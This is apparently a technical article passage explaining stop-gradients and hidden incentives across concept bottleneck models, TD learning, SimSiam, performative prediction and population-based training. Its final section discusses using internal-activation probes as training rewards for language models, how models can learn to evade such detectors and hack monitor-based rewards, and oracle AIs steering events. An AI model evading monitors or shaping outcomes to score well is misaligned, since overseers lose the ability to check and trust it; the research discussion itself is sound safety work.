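The team tested the schemes on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the x-rays, the label is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowed joints. For the birds, the label is one of 200 species, and the 112 concepts are all yes-or-no. X-ray errors in the table are root-mean-square errors.

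| Training | X-ray label | X-ray concepts | Bird label | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Label loss only | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Blocking the label loss did not worsen label predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered label accuracy on the birds by 4.4 percentage points. The joint bird model's concepts were slightly more accurate on average, so these figures provide no evidence that the label loss damaged them.

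Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, as a human expert might. This helped the independent models most, but it did not improve the joint bird model and slightly worsened a joint x-ray model with a small λ, which gives the label loss more influence. Passing probabilities instead of unbounded scores to the label predictor let these corrections help the joint bird model, but raised its error without corrections to 22.4%.

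### Two species with the same concept

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the label that the concept itself does not. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

I(y; ĉ | c)

which is how much the score ĉ reveals about the label y to someone who already knows the yes-or-no value c.

Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have black wings. The concept predictor gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because B's wings are a duller black. The true concept is 1 for both, so it cannot distinguish them. But a label predictor that receives the score s can learn

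probability of A = σ(100(s − 0.85))

where σ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is 99.3% for A's score and 0.7% for B's. The model identifies every bird, apparently by whether its wings are black. If an engineer rounds both scores to 1, the label predictor can only guess.

Leakage can also cause an accurate correction to turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a person sees that a bird of species B has black wings and raises the black-wings score from 0.8 to 1, the probability of species A rises to almost 100%.

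In joint training, the label loss would also move the scores, raising A's and lowering B's, while the concept loss pulled both towards 1. If the scores settled at 0.95 and 0.6, both would still round to 1, so the concepts would look perfectly accurate. In sequential training, the label loss doesn't move the scores, but the original difference between 0.9 and 0.8 remains.

### What the label loss adds to the scores

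In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured how much label information joint training adds. They trained x-ray models with a single concept each, which should not be enough to grade arthritis well. Averaged over the ten concepts, the label errors were:

| Source of the label prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| True concept | 0.69 |
| Independent model | 0.68 |
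| Sequential model | 0.64 |
| Joint model | 0.47 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with all ten, where its error was 0.42. Training with the label loss had evidently made that one score encode much more than the named concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues argued that sequential models have no incentive to learn the label before the concept layer, and noted that these models' errors were similar to those of the true concepts. But the sequential model's error was lower than the true concepts' in nine of the ten cases, by up to 0.09, while the standard deviation between runs was below 0.01. So some extra information was passing through the concept layer even without a label gradient.

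Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, show where the extra information in a joint model can come from. They created data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, in which the label is whether at least two are true, and named only two of the concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the third decides, so the best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is 75%. Jointly trained models with only two scores exceeded 90%, because each score also carried information about the missing concept. Each could predict that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

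### Leakage when the label gradient is blocked

Mahinpei and colleagues then tested sequential training on a task where the concepts should have been useless. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the concept predictor, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its scores. Since the true concepts never varied, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

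The scores already contained the information. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it, so images that all lack the concept can still get different scores. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the digit images varied, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The label predictor's own loss trained it to use this pattern. A stop-gradient can't prevent that, because it passes the scores forward unchanged.

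The amount of leakage depends on apparently minor design choices. In another test, with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, the label predictor reached 74.5% accuracy from the true concepts and 95.9% from the predicted scores. A model that used the original features reached 99.3%, so the scores retained most of the information useful for predicting the label. Squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, because it distorted the pattern that the label predictor was using.

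Even meaningless concepts leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by which side of a random plane in pixel space an image fell on. They again trained the models sequentially, then measured how accurately the models told odd digits from even, averaged over ten runs.

| Random concepts | From true values | From predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
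| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The true values also did much better than chance, because enough arbitrary yes-or-no facts describe an image fairly well. A concept can therefore help predict a label without having any meaningful connection to it. This is not leakage under the definition above, which covers only what the scores add.

Some papers still present sequential training as a remedy for leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that its method mitigates leakage because the concept predictor trains separately, but separate training mitigates only the leakage that the label loss would add. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses a stop-gradient to check whether agents in a cooking game were "hacking" their concept estimates. The isolated agents earned about as much reward as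 the jointly trained ones, which the paper presents as reassuring. But concept scores trained in isolation can leak too, so similar rewards don't show that either kind of agent used the concepts as intended.

In the bird data, the concept predictor can also learn about the label from the concept loss alone. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having them. A concept predictor can then lower its loss by recognising the species and learning which concepts go with it, without using the wings in the image. Blocking the label loss would not remove this shortcut. Margeloiu and colleagues found that "wing pattern" predictions depended on the whole bird in both joint and independent models, though they acknowledge that their methods for finding the relevant pixels may be unreliable.

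### Passing on only yes or no

One remedy is to use hard concepts, which give the label predictor only yes-or-no values, instead of soft concepts, which give it scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no is not always enough. If species B's score were 0.4 instead of 0.8, rounding would give 1 for A and 0 for B, and a label predictor trained on these values could still tell the species apart by the concept predictor's mistakes. Training the label predictor on true concepts prevents it from learning to use those mistakes.

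Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, take both precautions. They train the two parts independently on true concepts. To make a prediction, they draw 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting label predictions.

Their improved version is autoregressive, which means it predicts the concepts one at a time, each given the earlier ones, so it can learn, for example, that fur and scales don't occur together. They tested the models on birds and on hospital records, where the label is a warning score based on a patient's vital signs. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, a bird counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

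| Model | Hospital label | Bird label | All bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 45.9 | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Soft, sequential | 47.6 | 73.9 | 46.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 48.0 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 47.9 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 46.6 | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 48.5 | 81.7 | 81.4 |

The model with ordinary hard concepts scored 1.4 points lower than the joint model at λ = 0.1 on the hospital task and 3.2 points lower on the bird task. The autoregressive model closed most or all of that gap, but training it on the bird task took roughly five times as long as training a soft model. The hard bird models also had a larger label predictor than the soft ones and trained for more epochs, so hard concepts alone do not explain their advantage over the sequential model.

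With λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never predicted every concept correctly for a bird, but it classified the species correctly 82.1% of the time. The average concept error that Koh and colleagues reported, 3.1%, can hide this. Over 112 concepts, it amounts to about 3.5 wrong concepts per bird, and if those errors are spread evenly, nearly every bird has at least one.

Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved sequential models, while Havasi and colleagues found that corrections quickly made them less accurate, and attributed this to the loss of leaked information. The way each team made corrections may explain the difference. For birds, Koh and colleagues replaced a score with a high or low one typical of the training data, whereas Havasi and colleagues set the probability to exactly 0 or 1. Both teams found that corrections helped independent models.

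In independent training, the label predictor learns from perfect concepts but then has to use the concept predictor's imperfect predictions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that performance suffers because the two parts can't exchange information during training.

### Adding unnamed concepts

Hard concepts lose more accuracy when the named concepts don't contain everything needed to predict the label. To address this, Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, 100 of them for the birds. The label loss trains the unnamed concepts, while the label predictor receives the true values of the named ones. Because the unnamed concepts can carry the missing information, training can reduce the label loss without distorting the named scores.

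When they removed groups of named concepts from the training data, hard models with a side-channel matched the accuracy of soft joint models. Corrections to the remaining concepts also stayed effective. A user who wants a prediction based only on the named concepts can average over the unnamed ones, but then loses the accuracy they added. To measure how much the named concepts leave out, Havasi and colleagues use

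completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which equals 1 when the image x reveals nothing more about the label than the concepts c already do.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that a side-channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct the model. The first objection is reasonable because an unnamed concept may mean nothing to a person, but the second conflicts with the results of correction tests by Havasi and colleagues.

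### Leakage measurements from 2026

Recent benchmarks measure leakage directly. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use a score called concept-to-label leakage. For each concept it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the example with two black-winged species, the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 identify the label completely and the true concept says nothing about it, so the leakage is 1. After rounding, it is 0. Alshami and colleagues tested five kinds of model and found that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, and that more accurate concepts reduce leakage. Hard models often lost label accuracy and were difficult to train, so the trade-off persists.

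A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the same measure, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single run.

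*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests leakage by training models on shuffled concept labels. If a model predicts the label only through what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. Hard models did fall to chance or close to it. A model that represents uncertainty about its concepts reached 5% on a task with 100 classes, where chance is 1%. A model whose concepts come from another AI system instead of human annotations was almost as accurate as it was without shuffling, so its accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts mean what they are supposed to.

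Designers can also train a model to reduce leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a loss that penalises label information in the concept scores. Unlike a stop-gradient, this loss acts on the contents of the scores. It lowered measured leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145.

### Keeping leakage but making corrections work

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is often a mistake, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the birds, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed features identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as accurately as the independent model did.

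To keep such a model correctable, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. Independent training is the extreme case, in which this is the only label loss. With the added loss, correcting the leaky model's concepts improved its predictions. Its label predictor also relied on nearly the same named concepts as the independent model's. On average, the two shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

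The same loss even made an ordinary network correctable without any concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the network only to predict the label, while overwriting 22 of its internal values with the true concepts. When not overwritten, those values predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. The label gradient helped align the network with human concepts here, whereas in ordinary joint training it can pull the concept scores away from them.

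Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this does not make every correction safe. The added loss covers only corrections to all the concepts at once, but a busy expert may check just a few. They also prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model almost exactly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. Those conditions are that the unnamed features hold all the label information the concepts lack, and that information about each named concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

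Unnamed features stay fixed when a person changes a concept, so correcting a concept can make the label prediction wrong. Suppose one of these features records whether the label differs from the predicted concept. The concept predictor wrongly outputs 0, the feature records "different", and the label predictor correctly outputs 1. If a person corrects the concept to 1, the feature still records "different", and the label predictor wrongly outputs 0.

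Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting another concept increases the label loss. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, this penalty made harmful partial corrections much rarer and less severe without reducing concept or label accuracy. Their proof covers specially constructed cases, but in their experiments, too, corrections did more harm when the list of named concepts was less complete.

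## Predictors that can move what they are scored against

Concept predictors learn from fixed annotations, but other predictors can affect the answers they learn from, either because they compute part of the answer or because people act on their forecasts. Training can then lower the loss by making the answer easier to predict instead of improving the predictor. A stop-gradient on the answer removes this incentive from the gradient, but the incentive can return when an engineer or an algorithm selects models by their scores.

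### Value estimates that supply their own targets

Most critics use temporal-difference learning, which trains V on the same one-step error that PPO uses to compute advantages. With s′ for the next state, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and each step changes the parameters w by

step size × δ × ∂V(s)/∂w

The full gradient of ½δ² would replace the last factor with ∂V(s)/∂w − γ ∂V(s′)/∂w. A stop-gradient on V(s′) removes the second term, so researchers call this a semi-gradient method.

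A small game shows what the missing part would do. Play starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. The game then ends, with a reward of 1 after B and 0 after C. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The last column gives the total expected squared error over one game.

| Training | A | B | C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next estimate held constant | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
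| Full gradient | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The full gradient halves the loss but makes the estimates worse, which is an example of cross-objective gaming inside a single value function. It moves the values of B and C towards each other, which reduces the prediction error on the move from A.

An unbiased estimate of the full gradient needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting point, which real experience rarely provides. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists this and slow learning among the method's drawbacks. Learning is slow because the network often represents consecutive states similarly, so the two parts of the gradient nearly cancel. The paper also cites an argument that the semi-gradient usually leads to better policies, even where its value estimates fit less closely.

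The semi-gradient can diverge because its target moves whenever the parameters do. Suppose a single weight w gives one state the estimate w and the next state the estimate 2w. All rewards are 0, so w should be 0. With w = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first state's target is 1.98, and a step of 0.1 raises w to 1.098. The target is now about 2.17, further from the estimate than before, and repeating the step makes w grow without limit. If the game ends after the second state and the data include that state equally often, its update lowers w about four times as much as the first state's update raises it, so w shrinks toward 0. The divergence therefore depends on training data that differ from what the agent would normally see.

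*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) explains that the semi-gradient need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, so updates that follow it can diverge or oscillate even without random noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Baird's counterexample, a classic case in which this happens without a neural network. DQN, an influential early deep agent, had the same weakness. Its designers made it stable enough by training on stored experience and computing targets with a slowly updated copy of the network.

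Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, trace the instability to training on data from a different policy and to the network's nonlinearity. They prove that normalising the activations within a layer and penalising large weights can make training converge without stored experience or a slow copy. Their agent, PQN, converged on Baird's counterexample, where unregularised versions failed, and trained up to 50 times faster than DQN. PQN drops the slow copy, which limits how fast the target moves, but keeps the stop-gradient, which holds the target constant in each update so that the gradient doesn't favour moving the target to lower the loss.

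Settai and colleagues prove a related condition for very wide two-layer networks trained with added noise and a penalty on large weights. If the target stayed fixed, training would approach the best answer at some rate. Training on the moving target converges if that rate exceeds a measure of how strongly the target responds to the learner. The final values are biased, but Settai and colleagues bound the bias.

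Gradient TD methods take the full gradient of a different loss and have stronger convergence guarantees. Most deep agents, including DQN, SAC and PPO, nevertheless use the semi-gradient, according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That may change, because the gradient TD agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) outperformed a version of PPO, although the paper leaves some convergence proofs to future work.

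### Image features that collapse to a constant

A network can also learn image features by making its outputs for two altered versions of the same picture agree. The easiest way to make them agree is to output the same thing for every picture. Researchers call this collapse. The network gets a perfect score, but its features are useless.

SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, prevents collapse with a stop-gradient. An encoder turns two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of an image into features z₁ and z₂. A small predictor h then tries to turn each into the other. With D for the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest at −1 when two vectors point the same way, the loss is

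½ D(h(z₁), sg(z₂)) + ½ D(h(z₂), sg(z₁))

Chen and He trained the encoder on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its features to recognise 1,000 kinds of object.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimSiam | 67.7% |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| Stop-gradient, no predictor | 0.1% |
| Stop-gradient, untrained predictor | 1.5% |

Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and the features stopped varying between images. Accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing. The first two versions differed only in the stop-gradient, so this is unusually clear evidence that it matters.

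The third row shows that the stop-gradient is not sufficient to prevent collapse. Without a predictor, the first half of the loss trains z₁ to match z₂ and the second half trains z₂ to match z₁. Together they give exactly half the gradient that the loss would have without stop-gradients, so the stop-gradients change only its scale. Training with the untrained predictor also failed, but the loss stayed high and the features did not collapse.

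A constant output minimizes the loss with or without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient changes the path training takes, and researchers have offered several explanations for why this path avoids the constant output. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect alternates between estimating a target for each image and fitting the encoder to those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) points instead to a part of the gradient that pushes the features away from their common average.

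*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) needs no stop-gradient because its loss penalises collapse directly. The loss projects a batch of features onto many random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution differs from a bell curve. A constant output projects to a single spike, so collapse raises the loss. The method trained stably on more than 60 network designs and reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer. This accuracy is not comparable with SimSiam's because the network is much larger. Changing the loss can replace the stop-gradient when, as here, the designer can describe the bad solution.

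### A forecast that changes the event

A public forecast can influence its target without any connection inside the network. Suppose a newspaper's model forecasts the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

f = 0.2 + 0.6p

A common way to score such a forecast is by squared error, (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected error is

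f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

| Forecast p | Actual probability f | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the worst expected error of all. Another way to write the error shows why:

f(1 − f) + (f − p)²

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. A forecast of 1 is off by 0.2, so the second term is 0.04. But that forecast also makes the run so likely that the first term falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

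Squared error normally rewards honesty, since forecasting the true probability gives the best average score. This result requires that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

The forecast that training settles on depends on whether the gradient passes through f. If it does, the gradient is 0.2 − 0.4p. Starting from p = 0.6, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the forecast to 0.604, and it keeps rising until it reaches 1. From any start below 0.5, it falls to 0. If f is held constant, the gradient is 2(p − f) = 0.8p − 0.4. The same step from 0.6 then moves the forecast to 0.592, and it settles at 0.5 from any starting point.

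Engineers often hold f constant without writing a stop-gradient. When a model trains on recorded outcomes, the software treats each outcome as a fixed number, so the gradient omits the forecast's influence on it. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that, under suitable conditions, such training leads to self-confirming forecasts, for which f equals p. They also show that an apparently minor change to the training method removes this protection against rewarding influence. If a policy gradient treats the forecast as an action and the score as its reward, training favours forecasts that score well for any reason, including their effect on the event. The same happens with a Q-function that learns the average score of each possible forecast.

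### Stable and optimal predictions

The same distinction applies to any model whose predictions affect its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The paper calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it causes. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on those data, so retraining would leave it unchanged. In the bank-run example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

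Optimal predictions can be less extreme. In one of their examples, a coin's chance of heads is 0.6 plus a multiple of how far the forecast exceeds 0.5. If that multiple is 0.3, the stable forecast is about 0.64, which is accurate. The optimal forecast is 0.75, although heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time. With squared error, the optimum jumps to 0 or 1 once the multiple exceeds 0.5, as in the bank-run example, where the multiple is 0.6.

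Many organisations handle shifting data by retraining on the latest examples. In the bank-run example, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, approaching 0.5 with repeated retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this when the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is curved strongly enough. For squared error on a single probability, retraining converges if f changes by less than p does.

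A stable prediction may not exist if the outcome jumps in response to a small change in the prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and every prediction is wrong. Such jumps occur in practice, for instance when schools give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

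Their remedy is to choose at random among all the models produced during training. They prove that this mixture becomes stable whenever the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss is eventually about as low as the best single model's would have been on the same outcomes. Gradient descent with suitable steps meets this condition. The alternating retrainer doesn't, because its squared error is always 1, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25. The result holds however people respond to the predictions. But it takes the outcomes as given, so it doesn't ensure that the predictions cause good outcomes.

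### Several self-confirming forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more complicated version of the bank run, in which the actual probability is

f = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Now 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming. Near 0.6, a small change in the forecast changes the actual probability by about 1.2 times as much, so any deviation grows. A forecast of 0.55 leads to a probability of about 0.54, and continued training lowers both to 0.1. A forecast of 0.65 leads to a probability of 0.66, and continued training raises both to 0.9. Whether the bank ends up with a 10% or a 90% chance of a run depends on the forecast at the start of training.

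The squared error is the same at both endpoints, 0.09. A learner that accounted for its own effect would instead announce a run with certainty, because that raises the actual probability to 94.6% and gives the lowest expected error, 0.054. Holding f constant avoids this incentive, the worst in this example, but the newspaper can still end up with an accurate forecast of a run that the forecast helped to cause.

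High accuracy is weak evidence that a predictor did not influence the outcomes it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Treutlein and Hudson are interested in "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions and not act. They argue that an oracle with a stop-gradient is safer than one that maximises its score, because it reports what it expects and doesn't pick the self-confirming answer that scores best. The argument has several limits:

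- Their convergence proof covers smooth responses, small steps and a start close enough to a self-confirming forecast. Near that forecast, f must also rise more slowly than p.
- The method does not favour good outcomes over bad ones, so it is safest where the only self-confirming forecast is harmless.
- A system might steer events as part of its search for a self-confirming answer.
- A trained model may pursue something other than its training objective when it meets new questions.

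They consider oracles safest when they predict only what they can't influence.

Changing the scoring rule is an alternative to blocking the gradient, but it works only in simple cases. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. These rules must penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes, in which the probabilities responded linearly to the forecast. The forecast with the best squared-error score was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

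### How selection restores the incentive

Selecting models by their scores can reward a model for changing its data even when no gradient does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The copies include the learned parameters, and the method also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

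They built two environments in which a learner can improve its future score by doing worse now. In the simpler one, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0. The best immediate prediction for both is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other won't be random at the next step. This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but makes the next step easier.

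The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents only on the current reward, so the agents should learn to defect. Defection is the intended behaviour because it shows that the agent is not giving up current reward to improve its own future circumstances.

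The basic learners almost always behaved as intended in both environments without population-based training, but often did not when it was added, even though the losses and rewards were the same. In the dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Each agent's own gradient favours defection, but selection compares the agents after their earlier moves have taken effect, so it copies the cooperators. Failures became more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with more frequent selection.

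Surprisingly, agents also learned to cooperate when selection took place after every step, which should leave no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was using a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is enjoying the higher rewards that followed. They tested the two explanations separately:

- They replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer time horizon is enough to restore the incentive.
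- They trained agents by Q-learning on the current reward alone, with no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents mostly cooperated, because their own habits determined which rewards they saw after each action. This required specially chosen starting conditions, without which every agent defected.

The Q-learning result shows that the data path alone can sometimes have the same effect as selection.

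### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to the next copy at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, a competitor gets the benefit, so selection is less likely to favour that behaviour.

In both test environments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without selection. It worked less well with only ten agents and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating in every run.

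The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learns to predict which article a user will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in that type of article. Users who like what they see become more likely to return, so the audience changes too. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps.

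Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. More accurate recommenders might have more influence, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it is evidence about how selection affects that change, not about how strongly recommendations change people on real websites.

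Context swapping had no significant effect on these shifts when combined with selection. The copies start with identical users, but each audience then develops differently, and a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning.

Later work extends the concern to the routine choice of training settings. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search for the learning algorithm with the lowest total loss would favour algorithms that exploit their influence, even if the search starts with algorithms that don't. In the first bank-run example, suppose every forecaster starts at 0.9 and an engineer tries several learning rates, each with its own bank and readers. A forecaster with a learning rate of zero stays at 0.9 and has an expected error of 0.218, while one that learns properly moves to 0.5, where its error is 0.25. The engineer would choose the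 learning rate of zero because it gives the lower error.

Scoring every candidate on the same event avoids this. If the newspaper publishes 0.9, the probability of a run is 0.74 whichever forecast is being scored. An unpublished forecast of 0.74 then has an expected error of 0.192, against 0.218 for the published one, so the more accurate forecast gets the better score. Recommenders are harder to compare this way because nobody knows whether users would have clicked on an article they never saw.

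## Rewards computed from a model's own internal representations

While a language model processes text, its layers compute activations, which can hold information that the output doesn't show. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate, for example, whether a claim is false. Developers mostly use probes to monitor finished models, but some researchers propose making the probe's score part of the reward during training. A model trained this way can sometimes change the measurement that determines its reward.

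Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected to this idea in 2022, as did Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, in 2025. Training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both fewer bad thoughts and ones that are harder to detect. Developers could then lose a tool for checking the model, which is why Mowshowitz calls this "the most forbidden technique". The objection has a sound basis, because models can learn to evade a detector used in their training.

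### Three ways to connect a probe to training

Let h be the activations, θ the model's parameters and p(h) the probe's estimate that something is wrong. If an engineer adds p(h) to the loss, the gradient passes through the probe into the model:

(∂p/∂h)(∂h/∂θ)

As with the extra gradient term in a shared encoder, training can lower the probe's estimate by changing the activations, even if the model writes the same text.

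Alternatively, the engineer can use the score only as a reward. With R = −p(h), the update follows

sg(R) × ∂ log π(text)/∂θ

where π(text) is the probability that the model writes the text. The factor ∂p/∂h has gone, so the update contains no direct instruction to change what the probe reads. But the parameters that determine the text also determine the activations. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a penalty using only a probe's score can still shift the representations the probe reads, contrary to earlier work.

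A third arrangement gives the model's text to a frozen copy of the model, and the probe reads the copy's activations.

| Use of the probe | Gradient passes through it | Score for the same text |
|---|---|---|
| In the loss | Yes | Can change |
| As a reward, reading the model in training | No | Can change |
| As a reward, reading a frozen copy | No | Fixed |

When the reward is computed from a frozen copy of the model, training can raise it only by changing the generated text. Training can still favour text that the probe scores incorrectly, much as an actor can exploit errors in a critic it cannot change.

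### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. But in February 2026 he argued that the human brain uses a version of the technique that avoids the most obvious failure. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward must depend on particular activity inside its learned model of the world.

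Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. In his simplified model, the belief part represents a thought or plan as a set of features b, and the desire part applies learned weights w to score it. A positive score means that the plan seems good. Prediction errors train the belief part, while reward trains only the desire part. Written with a stop-gradient, the score is

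w · sg(b)

Suppose something like a probe reads the beliefs b and helps determine the reward. The reward can change how strongly a person wants to help the friend, but none of its gradient reaches the belief that the friend is suffering. That belief changes only when a different one would predict events better. The reward therefore creates no gradient that directly undermines the reading.

Byrnes concedes that desires still influence what people learn indirectly, by influencing what they do and attend to. For example, a person may learn to avoid an unpleasant reaction by directing their attention so that an accurate belief about what someone else feels no longer triggers the reward system.

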